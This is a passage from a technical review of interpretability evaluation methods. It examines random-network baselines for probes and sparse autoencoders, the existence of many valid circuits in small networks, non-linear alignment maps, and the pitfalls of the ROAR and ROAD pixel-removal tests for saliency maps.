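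High selectivity doesn't show that the network learned anything, either. English words ending in "-ly" are often adverbs, so if an untrained network receives the spelling of each word, a probe could use the ending to predict real tags but not random ones. Selectivity could then be high even though the network was never trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, overclaims when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity as a complement to tests on random representations.

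A network can also encode information without using it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) credits this distinction to a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues. Suppose a network classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and a probe can read the length of each review from its activations. The length may have no effect on the network's answers. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to remove that information from the activations and see whether the answers change. Comparing the probe with one trained on a random network can't settle this, because a trained network may also have learned information that its answers don't depend on.

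### A dead salmon and a random BERT

The title refers to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the task. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one test in twenty gives a false positive when there is no real effect, so 1,000 tests of a brain with no activity would produce about 50 false positives.

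*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT. The researchers gave all of the model's weights random values, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. They then found the main directions in which each layer's activations varied and tested whether activations along each direction correlated with the sentence being positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences with what the paper calls "nontrivial" accuracy.

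The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to survive one. This part of the demonstration therefore illustrates a known statistical error and provides little evidence about careful studies. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because film reviews contain words such as "awful" and "wonderful", and a BERT with random weights still turns different words into different activations. Some of that difference remains in the average, so a probe can detect it.

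### Testing a result against random networks

The paper proposes a significance test that applies to any method whose result can be scored. The researcher runs the method on the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The next step is to randomise the network B times and run the complete analysis on each copy, including training a new probe. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

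If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among all B + 1 networks. The extra 1 in the formula counts the trained network. With B = 20, a trained network that scores higher than every random one gets p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If exactly one random network matches it, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

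Twenty random networks are enough for a single test, but not for a search through many layers. To test each of BERT's 12 layers and keep the overall risk of a false discovery at 5 per cent, a researcher could use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The p-value for each layer would then have to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks.

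The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks in each. On the sentiment task, which used 1,000 IMDb sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. On the part-of-speech task, only probes on the middle layers did. Even those layers could not pass the Bonferroni threshold, because the smallest possible p-value with 100 random networks is 1/101, or about 0.0099. However, a run of neighbouring significant layers is less likely to be due to chance than a single one.

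The sentiment result shows how an effect can beat chance without beating a random network. Suppose guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, probes on 20 random networks score between 70 and 76 per cent, and a probe on the trained network scores 74 per cent. The trained network is 24 points above chance, but if three of the random networks score 74 or more, p is 4/21, or about 0.19. Most of the 24 points come from the text, because a random network preserves much of the information in the review's words. Only the part of the score above the random networks' scores could come from training.

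This result means that the probe's accuracy, however far above 50 per cent, is not evidence that training taught BERT about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and although it never became significant, a test can miss a real difference. Averaging over all the words may also have hidden something that a different probe would find.

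The third task tested whether a probe on pythia-160m, a small language model, could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers randomised the transformer layers but kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45), compared with about 38 per cent after a pass through all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, but the random networks varied so little that this difference was about 25 standard deviations by the end of the network.

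Comparing a trained network with a completely random one shows how much of a result could arise without any training. If the random network keeps the trained embeddings, the comparison instead shows how much the trained layers add. The paper recommends reporting which comparison was made, and lists others, including partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. Some of these suit only certain claims. For example, a rotation like the one in Network Dissection is a good test of whether single units are special, but a linear probe can usually undo the rotation, so the probe's accuracy would stay the same.

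## Do sparse autoencoders and circuits beat random baselines?

Researchers had known since 2018 that some saliency maps barely change when the network's weights are random. In 2023, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular as a way to split a language model's activations into separate concepts. One early paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). That paper and one by Bricken and colleagues (2023) described latents in small language models for subjects such as DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, other teams trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

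Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, list four kinds of score that researchers have taken as evidence that SAEs find a model's real features. The first is explained variance, which measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting x̄ every time scores 0. Label scores measure how well a description of a latent predicts which texts activate it. Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents predict a concept such as positive sentiment. Causal editing measures whether editing some latents changes one fact in the model's output without changing related facts.

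Bricken and colleagues compared a trained one-layer transformer with a random one, and their label scores clearly separated the two. Later teams found that this result does not extend to larger models.

### Autoencoders trained on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of models from Pythia, a family of open language models. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and five versions of each.

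| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | Every parameter, as it stood before training began |
| Re-randomised | Every parameter, redrawn with the mean and variance of the trained weight matrix it belongs to |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but the word embeddings keep their trained values |
| Control | The trained model, but every token gets fresh random noise in place of its embedding each time it occurs |

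They had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each latent. To score the labels, they gave the same model passages with some tokens marked and had it judge from the label whether the marked tokens activate the latent. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. On the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model. Each score came from only 100 latents, so the comparison could have missed a small difference.

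The control helps explain how a random model can score so well. A random model still gives the word "Tuesday" the same starting vector every time, just as random embeddings did in the probing experiments. An SAE can use one latent for that vector, and the label "the word Tuesday" will then predict the latent's activations almost perfectly. The label is correct, but the latent reflects a word in the text rather than anything the model learned.

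Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of its activation that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random models it was usually lower and did not rise, so their latents mostly kept responding to only one or a few tokens. High entropy alone doesn't make a latent abstract, because the control had high entropy throughout and its labels were no better than guesses.

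The researchers offer two possible reasons why latents from random models are so easy to label. Text may already have a sparse structure, with only a few of many possible features present at once, and a random network may preserve it. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, nearly all zero, and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same few active features. Alternatively, the network may add sparse structure of its own. When the team passed unstructured random numbers through a small random network, an SAE could rebuild the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs were sparse. They found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more in a transformer.

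The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The newer title identifies the scores as the problem, which fits the evidence better, since the entropy results show that SAEs do find different things in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that language may be a special case, because a rare word often corresponds to a concept, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare.

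### Artificial activations with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover the right features on artificial data, where the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

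In the easier version, every feature was equally common. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three types, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, use softer limits and recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent's direction. Yet these three SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.67, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, an SAE can approximate an activation passably using the wrong directions.

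In the harder version, some features were far more common than others, as in real models. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four types. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

Those percentages make the SAEs look worse than they would if common features counted for more. The features' frequencies ranged from about 6 in 100 activations down to 3 in a million, and missing one of the rarest is a much smaller failing than missing one of the most common. An SAE that recovered only the most common 8 per cent of features would cover about 55 per cent of all feature occurrences, and one that recovered the most common 43 per cent would cover nearly 99 per cent. But three of the four types still failed on the easier version, which had no rare features.

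Real features also tend to occur together, whereas these artificial features were independent. TopK again did best on another artificial benchmark that includes such correlations. With 20 latents active, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three types, although all four explained at least 77 per cent of the variance.

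### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs trained on real activations with versions whose training they restricted. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. The frozen-decoder baseline keeps the directions at random values and trains only the encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline keeps the encoder's weights random and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds. The soft-frozen decoder baseline starts with random directions and lets training change them, provided each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

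Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, whereas this control uses a fully trained model and randomises only part of the SAE. A random latent can therefore still pick up information that the language model learned.

The team trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, both open language models from 2024. In their headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. In the fuller results for one layer of Gemma, using BatchTopK, the baselines and ordinary SAEs are less evenly matched.

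| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing score of 0.69 came from the frozen decoder, and the editing score of 0.73 came from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matched the ordinary SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder in the table also had an advantage, because the team drew its random directions to vary in the same way as Gemma's real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, its probing score was 0.669.

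The interpretability score is a label score, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The soft-frozen decoder scored close to the ordinary SAE, but the frozen encoder scored much lower, with about 30 per cent of its latents above 0.7.

Sparse probing starts by searching all 73,728 latents for the one that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it. Among so many random directions, a few will separate the texts fairly well by luck, just as one of Network Dissection's many candidate labels can match a unit by luck. Guessing would score 0.5, so a random dictionary achieves most of the ordinary SAE's improvement over guessing.

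To test causal editing, the researchers take the model's activations for a word such as "Paris" and replace some of the latents with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still report that people there speak French. The score is the average of these two kinds of success. Changing nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the first and succeed completely on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore only slightly better than making no edit, although Korznikov and colleagues describe it as surprisingly good at this task. On the other two layers, even the ordinary SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.54, so we can learn little about any of the SAEs from the comparisons there.

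The statistics also don't support calling the scores a match. Across the three layers, ordinary SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs and baselines were equal.

### Is a soft-frozen decoder random?

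The soft-frozen decoder produced the closest matches on interpretability and editing, but it has considerable room to learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. At that limit, the direction is

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u can be any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose u, so a latent can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that it had nothing to do with at the start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

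Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted range of at least one of the 73,728 latents. This rules out a close copy of nearly any feature, but not partial alignment, which may be enough for editing.

Their results with tighter limits suggest that partial alignment matters. When they required a similarity of 0.95 to the starting directions, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and explained variance to 0.691. When they completely froze random directions of the same kind, the scores fell to 0.562 and 0.430. The small remaining freedom to move therefore made a large difference to both scores, but it didn't improve probing, where the completely frozen directions did slightly better (0.669 against 0.637). The soft-frozen decoder's success at editing shows that latents can be useful without moving far from a random start,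 but not that random directions would do as well.

Ordinary SAEs may also stay close to their random initialization. Korznikov and colleagues found that a tenth of the way through training one JumpReLU SAE, most of its latents' directions were still close to where they started, although explained variance had already reached 0.82, compared with a final 0.86. If this remained true at the end of training, it would be a problem for interpreting each latent as one concept, because most of the latent's direction would come from the random initialization.

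Defenders of SAEs could reply that latents represent concepts in groups. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with the best five latents. Because the gaps between SAEs and baselines were small (3 to 8 per cent), they concluded that the reply fails. But in five of their six combinations of layer and SAE type, the ordinary SAE's lead over the best baseline was larger with five latents than with one, which modestly supports the reply.

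### Many circuits for one small network

Researchers usually score a circuit by how well it reproduces the full network's behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether only one circuit can get a perfect score. All the networks in the study were trained, so it has no random baseline, but it tests the same assumption as a random baseline would, that a high score identifies what the network does.

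Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

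Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tested each match with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that swaps only the activations that supposedly hold some step of the algorithm. If the algorithm is there, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output does when the same swap is made in it. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed this test perfectly.

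Some of these explanations differ very little. In one circuit with 24 readings, the first two differ only in what the last gate would output if both of its inputs were 0, which never happens in this network. Other differences are substantial. One neuron in the same circuit can be read as either a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1) or a NOR gate (1 only when both are 0), depending on where the researcher draws the line between low and high activations. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many distinct explanations exist, but there is clearly more than one.

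As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but many remained. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a full language model, so the problem could in principle be milder there, but they put the burden of proof on those who think so.

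Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over interchange interventions. Makelov and colleagues objected that an intervention can work through normally dormant pathways, and Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model. This reply reasonably defends using a circuit as a tool, but it does not justify writing that the model works by "the" circuit.

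### Matching an algorithm to a random network

Researchers rarely expect particular neurons to represent a step of an algorithm, so they usually train an alignment map. This is a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which represent the step. Researchers swap those numbers between two inputs, then convert the list back into activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

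Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map's complexity, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. Under these conditions, the input can be identified exactly from the activations. An arbitrarily complicated map can therefore compute what the algorithm would do with that input and supply activations that produce the same answer, even though the researcher credits this computation to the network.

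The team showed that a computer can learn such maps in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested first works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a non-linear map, it matched randomly initialised models of every size on 100 per cent of the interventions. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start.

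Linear maps were a much better test. Their scores rose roughly in step with the model's learning of the task and were nearly perfect only once it was fully trained. But they sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may perform part of the task itself. Probes with a hidden layer had the same problem when they learned random tags almost as well as real ones, and Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled how powerful a probe should be.

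The non-linear maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples or that it will work on new ones. For a simpler task, the team also failed to match one algorithm that copies the first input before computing the answer. Scores stayed around 50 per cent with every type of map. They attribute this to a map that was not powerful enough.

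### Are the scores or the methods at fault?

These results are stronger evidence against the scores than against SAEs. A good label score shows that the label predicts the latent's activations, but not that training produced the latent. As with probes, researchers who attribute a result to the model's training need to compare it with a random model, and those who attribute it to the SAE's training need to compare it with a frozen SAE. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new type of SAE, with several runs of each, and comparing the SAE with the baselines separately on every score. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

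Some of the evidence counts against particular methods. Three popular types of SAE failed to find equally common, independent features even with the right settings, and a better score would not have changed that. An alignment map with no limit on its complexity is uninformative because it can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Neither result counts against TopK SAEs or linear maps, although TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen versions again did nearly as well as the trained one. How well SAEs do on practical tasks and new data is a separate question, because a latent that matches no true feature could still be useful there.

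## Does removing the important pixels and retraining measure importance?

A saliency map that changes with the network's weights can still highlight pixels the network ignores. To check for this, researchers delete the highlighted pixels by painting them grey, run the network again and measure how far its accuracy falls. They take a steep fall as evidence that the map found the pixels the network relied on.

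However, a photograph with grey holes is unlike the images the network was trained on, so accuracy may fall because of the holes themselves, regardless of what they cover. Deleting random pixels for comparison helps only partly, because scattered dots and one solid patch may affect accuracy to different degrees.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect in ResNet-50, an image network that classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs therefore remained, and the first network failed mainly because the damaged images were unfamiliar.

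### Remove and retrain

Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), makes retraining part of the procedure:

1. Train a network, then use the method under test to score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10 per cent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.
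4. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels.
5. Do the same with a random ranking and with an edge filter, neither of which uses the network.

The faster accuracy falls, the better the method's score. Hooker and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet, on photographs of food (Food-101) and on photographs of birds (Birdsnap). They tested the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, along with methods that combine 15 maps of the same image, each made after adding fresh random noise. If g is a pixel's score in one of these maps, the combined scores are

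SmoothGrad = mean(g)

SmoothGrad-Squared = mean(g²)

VarGrad = mean(g²) − mean(g)²

The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks on ImageNet, so lower numbers are better for the method.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
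| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

The three basic methods had looked successful without retraining, but under ROAR they generally did no better than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues write that the methods did worse than random at every level of removal, which is slightly too strong. Guided backpropagation beat the random ranking by a small margin on all three datasets when only 10 per cent of the pixels were removed.

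SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. The two methods behave alike because their formulas are nearly equal when the mean of g is close to zero, as it is for many images. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. The researchers left the reason for future work.

### The retrained network is a different network

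ROAR tests new networks trained on altered images, whereas the map explains the original network. For the earlier classifier that labels any picture with open water "boat", a faithful map highlights the water. If ROAR removes the water from every picture, a new network can learn to recognise the boats, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map scores poorly. A map that highlighted both the boat and the water would score better, although the original network ignored the boat.

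Hooker and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network. If it doesn't fall, either the pixels were unimportant or other pixels contained the same information.

They checked the test on artificial data, where each example is a list of 16 numbers:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with the label y = 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise

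Each example has its own random values of z and η, plus a little independent noise ε. The vectors a and d are the same for every example. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four of the 16 features contain z, which determines the label. All 16 contain shared noise from η.

Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone, and the researchers concluded that ROAR had correctly shown the ranking to be bad.

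But the original model uses those 12 features. Because they contain η, a least-squares model gives them non-zero weights to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the four informative features, so removing them damages the model. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four features that remain. ROAR correctly shows that the label can be predicted without the 12 features, but an explanation of the original model should include them.

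In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), Madsen, Meade and colleagues tried to solve the problem of duplicated information. If a film review contains both "great" and "loved it", a model may rely on "great" alone. After ROAR removes that word, the retrained model can rely on "loved it". Madsen and colleagues therefore recomputed the importance scores after each retraining, before removing more words. On the artificial data, they used a linear model's own weights as the explanation. Ordinary ROAR scored this explanation worse than the ideal ranking, but with recomputed weights the result matched the ideal.

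On hospital records of patients with diabetes, the gradient did better than a random ranking only when the scores were recomputed after each retraining. Across eight text datasets and two kinds of model, no method was consistently the best. Recomputing finds information that a single ranking misses, but each round explains a newly trained model, so the test moves further from the model whose decisions the researcher set out to explain.

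### Pixels that count against the answer

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced the worse-than-random results for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three small image datasets. They attribute much of these basic methods' poor performance to the order of removal, because ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first and saliency scores can be negative.

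Suppose a network distinguishes huskies from wolves, and pointed ears, which both animals have, count towards "wolf" and against "husky". ROAR deletes the ears from the wolf photographs, where their scores are high, and leaves them in the husky photographs, where their scores are negative. In the altered data, only huskies have ears. A new network can recognise huskies by their ears alone, even if the original scores were correct.

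Hooker and colleagues' results on Food-101 fit this explanation. When SmoothGrad of the gradient was used to rank the pixels, a network trained on only the highest-scoring tenth was 83.30 per cent accurate, and one trained on only the lowest-scoring tenth was 83.14 per cent accurate. Accuracy was about 68 per cent with a random tenth and 84.54 per cent with complete photographs. The lowest-ranked pixels were therefore about as useful as the highest-ranked. Hooker and colleagues also found that squaring the basic methods' scores, which removes the signs, made those methods slightly better than random.

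Cai and colleagues propose ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Another of their tests keeps the highest-scoring pixels and retrains only the network's last layer. Integrated gradients did best on the small datasets in this test, which they count in the test's favour because the method has the strongest theoretical basis. That argument is circular if the test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. But the test can contradict the theory, since integrated gradients did about as well as a random ranking on SwinT, an image transformer.

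### What the holes give away

The positions of the removed pixels can also reveal the answer. If a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map highlights the object, and ROAR removes it. The new network can then classify the image correctly based on which side has the missing pixels.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks on the masks alone, which show where pixels were removed but contain none of the photograph. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for complete photographs.

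They separate the two sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask, x′ is the altered image, and I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the remaining pixels add to the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third could offset the second, but it is zero if the mask can be determined from the altered image. A constant fill colour makes this easy, and a small network could identify the filled pixels almost without error.

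Rong and colleagues therefore fill in the removed pixels less conspicuously. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves the averaging equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to detect the averaged pixels.

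On CIFAR-10, the new filling made the rankings much more consistent. Removing the most important pixels first should favour the same methods as removing the least important first, but when removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, the two rankings of eight methods had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, it rose to 0.61. Retraining also made less difference to the ranking. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when they were removed last. ROAD therefore leaves out retraining. It took 33 seconds to test one method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

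Without retraining, the test again applies to the network that the map explains, but the original problem partly returns because the filled images still look unusual. When half the pixels were removed according to SmoothGrad of integrated gradients and replaced using the new filling, the original network was 45.63 per cent accurate and a retrained one 67.52 per cent. With a constant colour, the figures were 14.67 and 74.95 per cent, so the new filling reduced the gap from about 60 percentage points to 22.

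The improvement in consistency did not fully carry over to Food-101, where the rankings from ROAD's two removal orders had a correlation of −0.03, compared with 0.32 when removed pixels were filled with a constant colour and the model was not retrained. Rong and colleagues note that many of the methods' curves were close together, so small differences could change the ranking. They also argue that perfect agreement between the two orders may not be desirable, since a method could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

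### Blurring a map improves its score

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, found that smoothing the maps is another way to improve a ROAR score. Their own method did slightly worse than two methods with smoother maps. They suspected that smoothness was the reason, and the difference disappeared when they smoothed theirs.

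Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, investigated this systematically. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem about information. If someone alters a map without consulting the network or the image, the new map cannot contain more information about the network than the old one did:

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

A is the original map, Ã is the altered map, X is the image, and Z stands for the network and the explanation method. If ROAR measured how much information a map contains about the network, blurring the map should never improve its score.

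Song and colleagues prove that one can improve the score while destroying all of this information. Their example is an image with two pixels, X₁ and X₂, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct label is X₁. The map is (2, 1) or (1, 2), also with equal probability, and the larger number marks the pixel that the explanation treats as more important. The test sets that pixel to zero.

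When the map is (2, 1), the test deletes X₁, and the remaining pixel says nothing about the label. When it is (1, 2), X₁ survives. A new model trained on a mixture of both cases can reach 75 per cent accuracy at best:

| Altered image | Share of images | Best answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1 | 100% |
| (0, 1) | 1/4 | Either | 50% |
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 75% |

Suppose we replace both scores with their sum, then subtract a small amount, say 0.5, from the second. Since 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 are both 3, every map becomes (3, 2.5). The maps no longer contain any information about the explanation, but the test always deletes X₁. The new model's accuracy falls to chance, 50 per cent, and the ROAR score improves.

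The example depends on a lucky choice of which score to reduce. If the small amount were subtracted from the first score instead, the test would always delete X₂, and accuracy would rise to 100 per cent. The proof therefore shows that an uninformative change can improve the test result, but not how often this happens.

Song and colleagues blurred real maps before running the ROAR and ROAD tests. They used three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, for 81 comparisons. Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. Another simple filter, which replaces each score in a map with the highest one nearby, improved them in 74 and 76, respectively. Some of the differences were small, and results were inconclusive for GradCAM, whose maps are already coarse.

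A defender of ROAR could reply that blurring may make a map more accurate. Averaging several noisy measurements of a length adds no information either, but it usually gives a better estimate. If gradients are noisy, blurring might also produce a better ranking of the pixels, and the higher ROAR score would be deserved. The inequality doesn't rule this out, because it limits the information in a map, not how well the map's highest scores match the pixels that matter.

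Random maps avoid this objection, because they contain nothing about the network to begin with. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. The retrained networks had the following accuracies:

| Removed at random | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
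| One block | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

Removing 90 per cent of the pixels as a block left 5.3 per cent accuracy after retraining, while removing the same share as scattered single pixels left 62.0 per cent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so scattered holes leave much of the picture recognisable, but a large block can hide the whole bird. ROAR would rate the block as a far better explanation, although neither ranking depends on the network.

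Smoother maps also tend to score better without any blurring. Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels in a mask, which is lower for smoother masks. Across methods, total variation accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of removal. This is only a correlation, and smoother methods could also be more faithful. But together with the random-block results, it makes a ROAR ranking hard to interpret unless the maps are about equally smooth.

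### Can the original ranking stand?

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation could produce maps more faithful than random ones and still do poorly on this test. Negative scores and revealing masks can both keep accuracy high after removal, and a ranking that scatters the holes leaves many useful neighbouring pixels in place. Hooker and colleagues still showed that these methods' apparent success without retraining was poor evidence for them, and the later criticisms don't affect that point.

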